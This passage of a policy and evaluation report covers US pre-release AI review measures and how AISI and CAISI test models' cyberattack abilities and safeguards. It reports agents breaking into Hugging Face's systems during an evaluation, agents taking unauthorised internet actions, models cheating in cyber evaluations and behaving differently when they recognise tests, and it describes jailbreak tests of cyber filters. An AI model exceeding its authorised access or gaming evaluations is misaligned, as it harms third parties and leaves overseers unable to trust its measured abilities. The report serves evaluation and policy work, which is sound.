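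The framework does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The White House told major developers so in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). A private preview would give the government some information about such a model, but limits on who may use it have little effect once the developer has published it. The exclusion applies to the open-weight models of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese companies that worry Washington most and that would be unlikely to volunteer anyway.

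#### The NSA's wish for "all the models"

On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He said many conversations were under way with frontier developers, but he didn't name them or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased system. Defense One noted that "access" could cover use of a company's service, a copy running inside a government network, or security testing.

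Kosiba's wish goes well beyond the order, under which developers may offer the government only models that pass the threshold, and only for a month. It fits better with a separate national security directive from June, which told intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay and to avoid depending on one supplier. Defense One cites New York Times reporting that the NSA was already trying out Mythos to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. There are good technical reasons for the NSA to be the judge, since few others know as much about breaking into networks, but its own interest in the models gives it a reason to want as many as possible to pass the threshold.

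#### Use since August

The government was reviewing unreleased models before the framework existed. OpenAI worked closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and on 21 July Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini. Less is publicly known about reviews after August. Kosiba's remarks didn't establish that the programme was fully running or that any company had submitted a model through it. In September Defense One (2026) still described the NSA as helping to implement the order, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not released the framework's text. In mid-October outsiders were still asking which models it covered. A model may well have gone through the review since then without a public announcement.

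### The argument over secrecy

Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that wants enforceable federal rules on AI, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually argues against regulation, complained of a "de facto licensing regime". People who want more regulation and people who want less made much the same complaint, because neither group can check the unpublished rules.

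Smaller developers objected on commercial grounds that only a handful of companies had discussed rules that may shape the market for everyone else. Nolan reports a worry among open-weight developers that customers will come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. Some observers, however, thought exemption helps companies trying to catch up because they face fewer obstacles. Both effects are possible, and which is larger would depend on whether buyers learn that a model has passed a review. The order sets up no public certificate that would tell them.

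Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not respond.

A White House official told Axios that the administration had no obligation to "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. The order does not require publication, so the White House could keep the framework private without giving a reason.

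A better argument for secrecy applies to at least part of the scheme. If the NSA published its test tasks, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer be a reliable measure of ability. Tasks built on real attack methods could also teach attackers. Publishing the threshold would show foreign intelligence services which abilities the United States considers alarming, and a developer could stop just short of it. The Semafor column argues that the review can't certify a model as safe, since nobody knows how to do that yet, and that its real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming. A government would want to keep that knowledge private.

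Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable but thinks the government could publish much more. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) uses export controls as an example. For decades the government has published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that bring a product under the rules, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggests a public threshold for AI based on computing power or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review, while the detailed tests stay secret.

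The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a model's hacking ability, unlike the length of an encryption key, isn't chosen by an engineer and is unknown until someone tests it. Computing power is easy to count but predicts cyber ability only roughly, so a public screen based on it would flag some harmless models and might miss a specialised one. A false alarm would do little harm, though, if it led only to a conversation with the government.

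The arguments for classifying the benchmark apply with less force to the framework. Rules on how long the government may keep a model, which officials may see it, how a company can contest a finding and what makes an organisation a trusted partner are ordinary administrative rules, and publishing them would not help anyone attack a network. Five Democratic senators asked about many of these points in a letter of 4 August, reproduced in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They requested the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority for doing so, and an explanation of how a company could submit evidence or appeal. They also asked whether outside experts could help with the benchmark.

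The senators argued that secrecy weakens American companies too. They said customers who can't predict whether a model will stay available will avoid depending on it, and some will turn to Chinese models. As evidence, they cited a Chinese laboratory whose share price roughly doubled after the June export controls. One company's share price is weak evidence of a shift among customers, and the senators didn't show that the controls caused the rise. Their worry is still reasonable, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable worldwide within hours.

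### Bills, and an accord without legal force

The Federation of American Scientists wants to improve the order without making it compulsory. It proposes independent assessors and published criteria for partners, but would leave the final decision to cleared federal agencies, much as they do when they authorise cloud services under FedRAMP. Several members of Congress have gone further than this.

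Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act in July. It would require developers to give the NSA a covered model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The NSA would send guidance, which the developer could ignore. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that the bill doesn't provide for tests that run past 21 days or for disputes over the results. An unfinished test presumably wouldn't delay release, since release doesn't depend on the tests.

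In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same month. It would put oversight in the Commerce Department, led by a new under secretary who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's development work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan has said that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, where people can question it, rather than in the national security apparatus.

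The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, takes the opposite approach and would make the NSA the reviewer. Developers would hand over each covered model before its first release and again after substantial modifications, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check the model for serious cyber threats and for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, as MeriTalk reported. In general, the developer could deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government failed to finish in time.

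| Measure | What the government gets | Power over release | Last reported status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' access before release to other trusted partners, if the developer agrees | None under the order | In force; framework unpublished | White House |
| Secure AI Act | Access for the NSA at least 21 days before a model enters commerce | None, but fines of at least $100,000 a day for withholding access | Proposed in July | King & Spalding |
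| FRONTIER Act | Assessments by licensed private organisations | Commerce could suspend or restrict development | Introduced in July | WLRN |
| American AI Security Act | 30 days' access for the NSA, plus a possible 30 | Release generally waits for the NSA's recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline | In two House committees | MeriTalk |
| White House accord | No access to models | None | Signed on 29 September | Mascellino |

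Pressure for a law rose sharply in September. An Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Two days later the president dismissed the calls, asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

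On 16 September a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate to ask for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. ARI (2026) published the letter.

On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass another of his bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. A single objection blocks such a request, and Republican Ted Cruz objected. The Senate never voted on the bill, so his objection doesn't show that a majority opposed it. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner meant to continue but expected Congress to be away until after the November elections. Cruz was working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, on a bill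 about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, according to Semafor. But on the morning of Warner's attempt, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

The same day, the president and the heads or presidents of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

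The accord covers more than the order does, extending to biological and chemical risks, models that break into systems their developers never meant them to touch, and the whole period of training. Yet none of its layers gives the government a model to test. The president called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements, though its text says lawmakers might eventually turn the measures into law. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* noted that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and the heads of AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft had been at the August briefing on the framework, so the two voluntary schemes have overlapping but different membership.

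On 3 December officials and the signatories agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027. By then each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to White House wording quoted by CNA (2026). These are the first commitments under the accord with deadlines that an outsider could check. A company that missed one would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but no penalty.

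### Whether review should be compulsory

The best argument for a compulsory review is competition between developers. A developer that delays a model for a month while its rivals don't may lose customers, so a voluntary review works only while it puts developers at almost no disadvantage. Sacks praised the 30-day window for that reason. The companies most likely to skip a voluntary review are those in the greatest hurry, and their models may have had the least testing. In September the heads of four rival laboratories agreed publicly that development should slow down. None of them can easily slow down alone, but a rule that binds everyone would let each of them do so. Amodei had already responded to the June order by proposing mandatory third-party testing, according to Lau and colleagues.

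Gottheimer adds that private evaluators can't replace a government review because they lack the capacity and security clearances. The clearances matter most when the answer to a test is secret, as with nuclear weapons or the NSA's own attack methods.

The June export controls gave supporters another argument, which is that the United States already has a form of compulsory control over releases, but without a published standard or a deadline. A statute could supply both. On this view, developers face compulsion either way and might prefer to have rules.

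Opponents can reply that a statute might add to the existing powers rather than replace them. A company could pass the NSA's review and still receive an export control order, unless Congress also limited the use of export controls on models. MeriTalk's account of the American AI Security Act mentions no such limit.

Critics' strongest argument is that a delay hurts defenders. The models under review are also the best tools for finding and repairing flaws, so holding one back for 30 or 60 days leaves defenders without it while attackers use whatever else is available. Chinese developers of open-weight models would not have to wait, and a review that slowed only American companies would reduce the lead that gives defenders their head start. A month's delay is minor if rivals are a year behind but serious if they are three months behind. Early release to trusted partners would reduce this harm,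 but the American AI Security Act would start its review before a model's initial release, which could include release to partners.

Compulsory review would also give the government leverage over companies it dislikes. Londoño's fear about the choice of partners applies more strongly to power over release. The Department of War's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk gives that fear a real basis. Clear criteria and a right to appeal to the courts would reduce the danger, but both are hard to reconcile with a classified threshold.

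The deadline clause in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill is meant to address some of these problems. It prevents an overworked or hostile agency from blocking a model by doing nothing. But it also means that an agency that lacks staff approves models by default, so the review may become a formality for the models that take longest to understand. The clause protects developers well against delay, but less well against a reviewer that finishes on time and makes unreasonable recommendations.

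Warner's 21-day bill avoids most of these objections because it makes access compulsory but leaves the release decision to the developer. The government would learn what was coming and could warn those at risk, but no official could hold up a launch. The bill is weakest where people most want a review, when a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees or doesn't care. The government would then be well informed but would have to fall back on export controls. The case for compulsory access is considerably stronger than the case for compulsory approval, because access requires little of developers beyond what the order already invites them to do. Approval would require confidence that the NSA's tests can tell a dangerous model from a merely impressive one.

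Neither would have covered the incident that did most to revive interest in legislation. In July OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation that involved an unreleased model. No release was imminent, so a review tied to release would not yet have begun. In its letter to the Senate, the coalition asks for models to be examined before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally, and the FRONTIER Act and the accord both apply to what companies do during development. These measures address the problem more directly than a pre-release review of any length.

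## How evaluators measure what a model can do

The NSA's benchmark is classified, so the public knows how governments test what AI models can do mainly from two bodies that publish results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported on American models, including Mythos Preview, and CAISI mostly on Chinese models that anyone can download. Their methods overlap a good deal, and both use Inspect, testing software that AISI released as open source in 2024.

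### Choosing a risk and building tasks

An evaluation starts from a harm, such as a break-in at a company or a biological attack. Testers can't measure the harm itself, so they look for a task they can score that draws on the same abilities.

Cyberattacks are the easiest of these harms to turn into tasks, because a computer can check the result. Testers hide a secret string of text in a system and check whether the model has found it by the end of the run. Biology and chemistry are harder because testers won't let a model help make a pathogen. They use written questions and planning exercises instead, and experts or another AI model grade the answers. A good score doesn't show how much the model would help a real person in a laboratory.

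Public American results on biology are limited for this reason. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, scored 91.4%, and the restricted Mythos Preview scored 92.9%, too close for the test to be useful in distinguishing them. CAISI also put a private set of sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2, but it scored only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. CAISI may well use better tests on the models it examines in confidence.

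In October 2026 AISI reported testing whether leading coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If an agent can do this, restricting the original tool protects less than it seems to.

Most of the detailed public evidence is about cyber, where testers use three main kinds of task.

**Security puzzles.** In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model must exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to retrieve hidden text, called a "flag". Each puzzle tests a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels, from non-expert to expert. CAISI's CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult puzzles from a platform built at Arizona State University.

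**Simulated company networks**, which testers call cyber ranges, measure whether a model can plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes over a long task. A real attack takes many steps across many machines, and a model that is good at each step may still fail to carry out the whole attack. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers on four connected networks. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it can break in. Testers count the steps completed, so a failed run is informative too.

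ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how far a model can exploit flaws in real software. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the vulnerable version and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns up to 16 flags for each vulnerability, for results ranging from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code.

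ExploitBench doesn't measure whether a model can discover a flaw, because the patch shows where the flaw is. Discovery is the ability that agencies most want for their own defensive work. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the private evaluator Irregular, comes closer to measuring it. It reports that OpenAI's model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model scored 52% on evading a defender's detection and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, so a model can get much better at breaking in without getting better at avoiding detection.

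### Tools, safeguards and budget

A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands on a computer and feeds the output back to it. CAISI uses a simple scaffold in which the model reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats. Using the same scaffold for every model makes comparison fair, but it also means no model gets the custom tools a determined attacker might build for it.

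Seemingly minor settings can change a score. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had recommended, and without it the scores were 5 to 10% lower. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to make sure any weak scores weren't caused by errors in its own set-up.

Testers then decide which safeguards to remove. For its capability tests, CAISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards, which are the filters around a model. It did not test any version without the refusals learned in training, so a refusal could still have lowered a score.

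A model's measured performance depends heavily on how many tokens it may use, which testers cap partly because long runs cost money. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for its easier puzzles, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for the simulated networks. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the limit, so the published result understates what it could do with a larger budget.

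The benefit of a larger token budget varies by model and task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that scores rose substantially with more tokens, but by very different amounts across benchmarks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that an anonymous "Model E" hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a public set of security puzzles. Doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely helped, probably because the model had been using its budget unproductively. Testers have to plot a model's success rate against its budget to learn whether a cap is holding it back.

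Budgets from different testers are also hard to compare. An agent rereads much of its own history at every step, so most of its tokens are repeated input. CAISI therefore counts output tokens in full, but unique input at 23% and total input at 2%. Its cap of 1 million weighted tokens for a puzzle can correspond to tens of millions of unweighted tokens.

### Mythos Preview on the 32-step network

For its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, AISI tested the model on puzzles and simulated networks. On expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025, the model succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs.

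AISI then gave the model ten attempts at The Last Ones. It took over the whole network in three of them, which no model had done before, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

Mythos Preview failed to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the systems that run industrial machinery. It got stuck in the network's office-computing section, so the failure revealed little about whether it could attack industrial systems.

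AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access and told it to attack. The test ranges had no defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

A few weeks later AISI received a newer checkpoint of the same model. The newer checkpoint solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

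### What ten runs can show

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Suppose a model succeeds in three of ten attempts at a network. The best single estimate of its success rate is 30%, but a model with quite a different true rate could easily have produced the same result by luck.

Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which is the 95% confidence interval. If the true rate were 7%, the model would succeed three or more times in fewer than 3% of such ten-run tests. If it were 65%, the model would succeed three or fewer times in fewer than 3% of them. Thirty successes in 100 runs would narrow the interval to about 21% to 40%, but the test would cost ten times as much.

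An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a high success rate. If the true success rate is 30%, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is about 97% (1 − 0.7^10). This assumes that the attempts are independent, but on a real network an early failure may alert the defenders, who then make the next attempt harder.

Now suppose the model fails all ten times. A model with a true success rate of 26% would do this about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so testers can't rule out a rate that high at the usual 95% confidence level. This matters to defenders because a model with that rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in its next ten attempts. To bring the upper limit down to 3%, testers would need about 100 attempts with no successes.

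These calculations also apply to AISI's comparison of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, which had six and three solves out of ten. If the two were equally capable, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 37% of the time, by a standard test for small samples. The newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower three times, while the older one never did, which makes a real improvement more likely.

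A confidence interval reflects only the random variation between runs of the same test. All ten attempts took place on one network, so even 1,000 more there would reveal little about how the model would perform against a company with a different network. Testers reduce that uncertainty by building more networks, which takes months. AISI has released a tool called optstop that can reduce repetition by stopping tests once the estimates are precise or stable enough.

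### Comparing a model with people

A success rate is hard for a minister to interpret without knowing how hard the task was, so AISI expresses difficulty as the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of its security puzzles and asked experts to estimate the times for the rest. It then uses a model's results across all the puzzles to calculate a time horizon, the length of task the model completes with a chosen reliability. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

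In November 2025 AISI estimated that these horizons doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so the trend doesn't depend on one unusual release. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by a wide margin.

AISI couldn't measure the task length at which Mythos Preview's success rate drops to 80%, because that requires tasks the model sometimes fails, and AISI's puzzles had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a 2.5-million-token limit.

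AISI keeps the low limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI has only a few expert timings for the six longest puzzles, and a different expert might have been much faster or slower.

### CAISI's public reports

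CAISI compares models mainly with one another. In its September 2025 report, the first in a series on Chinese models, three DeepSeek models trailed four American ones "across almost every benchmark", as quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. The report also compared the models' security, cost and adoption. In the following months, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

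CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams, to combine a model's test scores into one measure of ability. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). A model therefore succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI rescales both numbers so that a gain of 400 points in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model 400 points above a task succeeds about 91% of the time, and one 400 points below it succeeds about 9% of the time.

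The method can place models on one scale even if they took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. CAISI's overall scale draws on 35 models and 15 benchmarks. However, the method assumes that a single ability underlies every score, and the cyber results don't fit that assumption well. In the GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview captured 57.2% of the available flags on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 captured 40.7%. On the security puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. A single cyber score would hide Mythos Preview's advantage in building exploits, the skill that most worried Anthropic.

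CAISI's private tests also serve as a check on developers' claims. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI measured it as significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI had created and believed no model had seen in training. The scores for Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2 are also consistent with models having seen public benchmark tasks in training. The two models differed by about 14 percentage points on a public benchmark of software repairs, but by 38 points on CAISI's private PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language. Some of the increase may reflect harder tasks.

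In July 2026 the two governments' testers jointly assessed Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, as they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and finished the network once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

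Four publicly released closed models had already solved The Last Ones when Kimi K3, a model due for open release, solved it once. The Kimi K3 result matters for restricted models because it showed that Anthropic's head start for defenders was getting shorter.

### Zero Energy

The Last Ones has a planted route to the goal and weak defences, so success there proves less than it seems to. AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for corporate, management and research systems. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. AISI planted no route through it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete path to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2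 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved this hardened cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had expected no public model to solve it in 2026. The testers gave the models only an objective, which was to recover a coded form of the research administrator's password. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

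| Model | Simulated network | Complete solves | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | CAISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | AISI |
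| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | Diario TI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Diario TI |

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in tokens per run, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would get the same result about 5% of the time. But even 78%, about the lowest plausible rate, is high for an attacker who can buy another attempt for $168.

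A misconfigured router in the network, which AISI's checks missed, let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting computer without first breaking into the outer ones, though they still had no passwords. AISI said the models had in effect started "from a position of assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the models could break into a company from outside. It is still good evidence that the newer models are far better than GPT-5.6 Sol once inside, because the older model failed on the same network.

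Other conditions also favoured the models. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team, AISI had turned off one of Windows' password protections because it clashed with the simulation, and the software patches dated from before September. Some conditions worked against the models, and Help Net Security notes that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the results. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The findings are a minimum for what the models can do on this network, but that doesn't make them a minimum for real companies, which may have people watching.

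### Writing up for decision makers

Both testing bodies translate their results into time by finding which earlier model did about as well, because the number of flags a model captured is of little use to an official deciding whether to restrict it. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

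A single figure for China's lag can mislead because the lag in one ability may differ from the overall lag. CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro covered all its abilities. On cyber alone, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months before them, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Policymakers relying on a lead in cyber should use the cyber figure.

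The write-up of Zero Energy shows how testers and advisers can divide the work. AISI reported the result with a long list of caveats, and the NCSC published a companion piece on what organisations should do. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, wrote that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He told organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and he expected models that anyone can download to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. His conclusion goes further than the test result because it also draws on what the NCSC knows about how badly many real networks are run. Readers can tell which part comes from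 the test and which from his judgement, and can disagree with either.

### What capability tests can miss

Time is the most practical limit. According to Diario TI, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month. Twelve runs at the median length would take about 185 hours in total, nearly twice those four days, so AISI must have run several at once. At GPT-6 Astra's speed, a single run would have taken almost two days. Such a schedule leaves little time to study a surprising result, try a better scaffold or start again after finding a fault.

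Kimi K3's testers published their results a week after the model's release and could run only selected cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted it. CAISI was less certain of the model's overall cyber ability than of other models', because the agency based its estimate on ExploitBench alone.

Testers with little time or money tend to underestimate a model. If it fails, the task may be beyond it, or the testers may have given it a poor prompt, an awkward tool or too few tokens. A success is much easier to interpret, provided the model solved the task in the intended way. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore takes more effort than showing that it has one, and readers can't easily judge that effort without details of the budget and set-up. CAISI and AISI both publish these details for the models they report on.

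A successful test result can also be misleading. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats when it gets the answer in a way the test was not meant to measure, such as by finding a solution left in the test environment. Testers can only catch this by reading records of what the model did, and a run of many hours produces far more text than a person can read. AISI has released a tool, Transect, to help with this. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

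Evaluators may test a different version of a model from the one people eventually use. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, under the same product name, solved The Last Ones twice as many times as the earlier one, although chance could explain part of the increase. AISI concluded that large jumps in ability don't always come with a new release. The White House reportedly prefers launch-ready models, which would reduce this problem.

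Many tests also quickly become too easy to distinguish between strong models. On the three mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, all five models scored 95% or higher, so the tests couldn't rank them. AISI's cyber puzzles had the same problem. Zero Energy took five months to build, and some models solved it the first time AISI used it. It can still measure weaker models and show how much time and money stronger ones need, but it can't show which of two models that always succeed is more capable. AISI plans a version with stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

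Safety rules also limit realism. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that most testing could resume, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which was safer but meant the models couldn't look up documentation or download tools, as an attacker's model could.

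Classified tests have all these limits, and outsiders can't check the results. Readers could discount the Zero Energy result for the router fault only because AISI published it. The NSA could keep its tasks secret and still publish the number of runs, the budget and the safeguard settings. Without those, a developer or a member of Congress can't tell whether a model passed the threshold clearly or by luck in three runs out of ten.

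## Checking safeguards and protecting a model in government hands

Testers usually measure a model's abilities with its filters off, so officials have to find out separately how hard its safeguards are to bypass. If an agency will hold the model or work with it, officials also have to check whether the agency can protect it from thieves and careless insiders.

Fable 5 has the best public record on safeguards, which are all that separates its users from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

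### What Fable 5 blocks

Anthropic's system card for the two models describes a two-stage check for cyber misuse. In every conversation, a small detector reads the numbers the model computes as it works. If the detector flags something, a separate language model examines the exchange and helps decide whether to block it. At launch, blocked requests on most interfaces went to Opus 4.8, and the user was notified. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had taken over the biology questions by August.

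After Fable 5 returned to the market in July, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber filters should and shouldn't stop. They should always stop ransomware, sabotage of physical systems and other work that helps attackers far more than defenders. They should also stop penetration testing and exploit development, which security staff do every day, because the filters have no good way to check who is asking or what permission they have. Debugging, fixing known flaws and analysing logs should go through. Work such as scanning public systems falls in between, and Fable 5 deliberately blocked a large part of it as a "safety margin" against harmful requests that look harmless.

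Fable 5 was allowed to look for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, but not for those that only it could find. This boundary therefore moves whenever competitors release a better model.

### Refusals, expert hours and false alarms

The simplest safeguard test is a fixed list of harmful requests. On Anthropic's list, which covers 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages, Fable 5 responded harmlessly 96.94% of the time without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 98.51% in the chat app. Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher on both, at 97.46% and 98.79%. The new filters barely affect these scores because they act on only a few subjects. An outside partner that tested only cyber requests found that Fable 5 complied with none, even when testers tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

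Single questions are an easier test of safeguards than a real attack, which takes many steps. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the model's cyber filters triggered in 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns.

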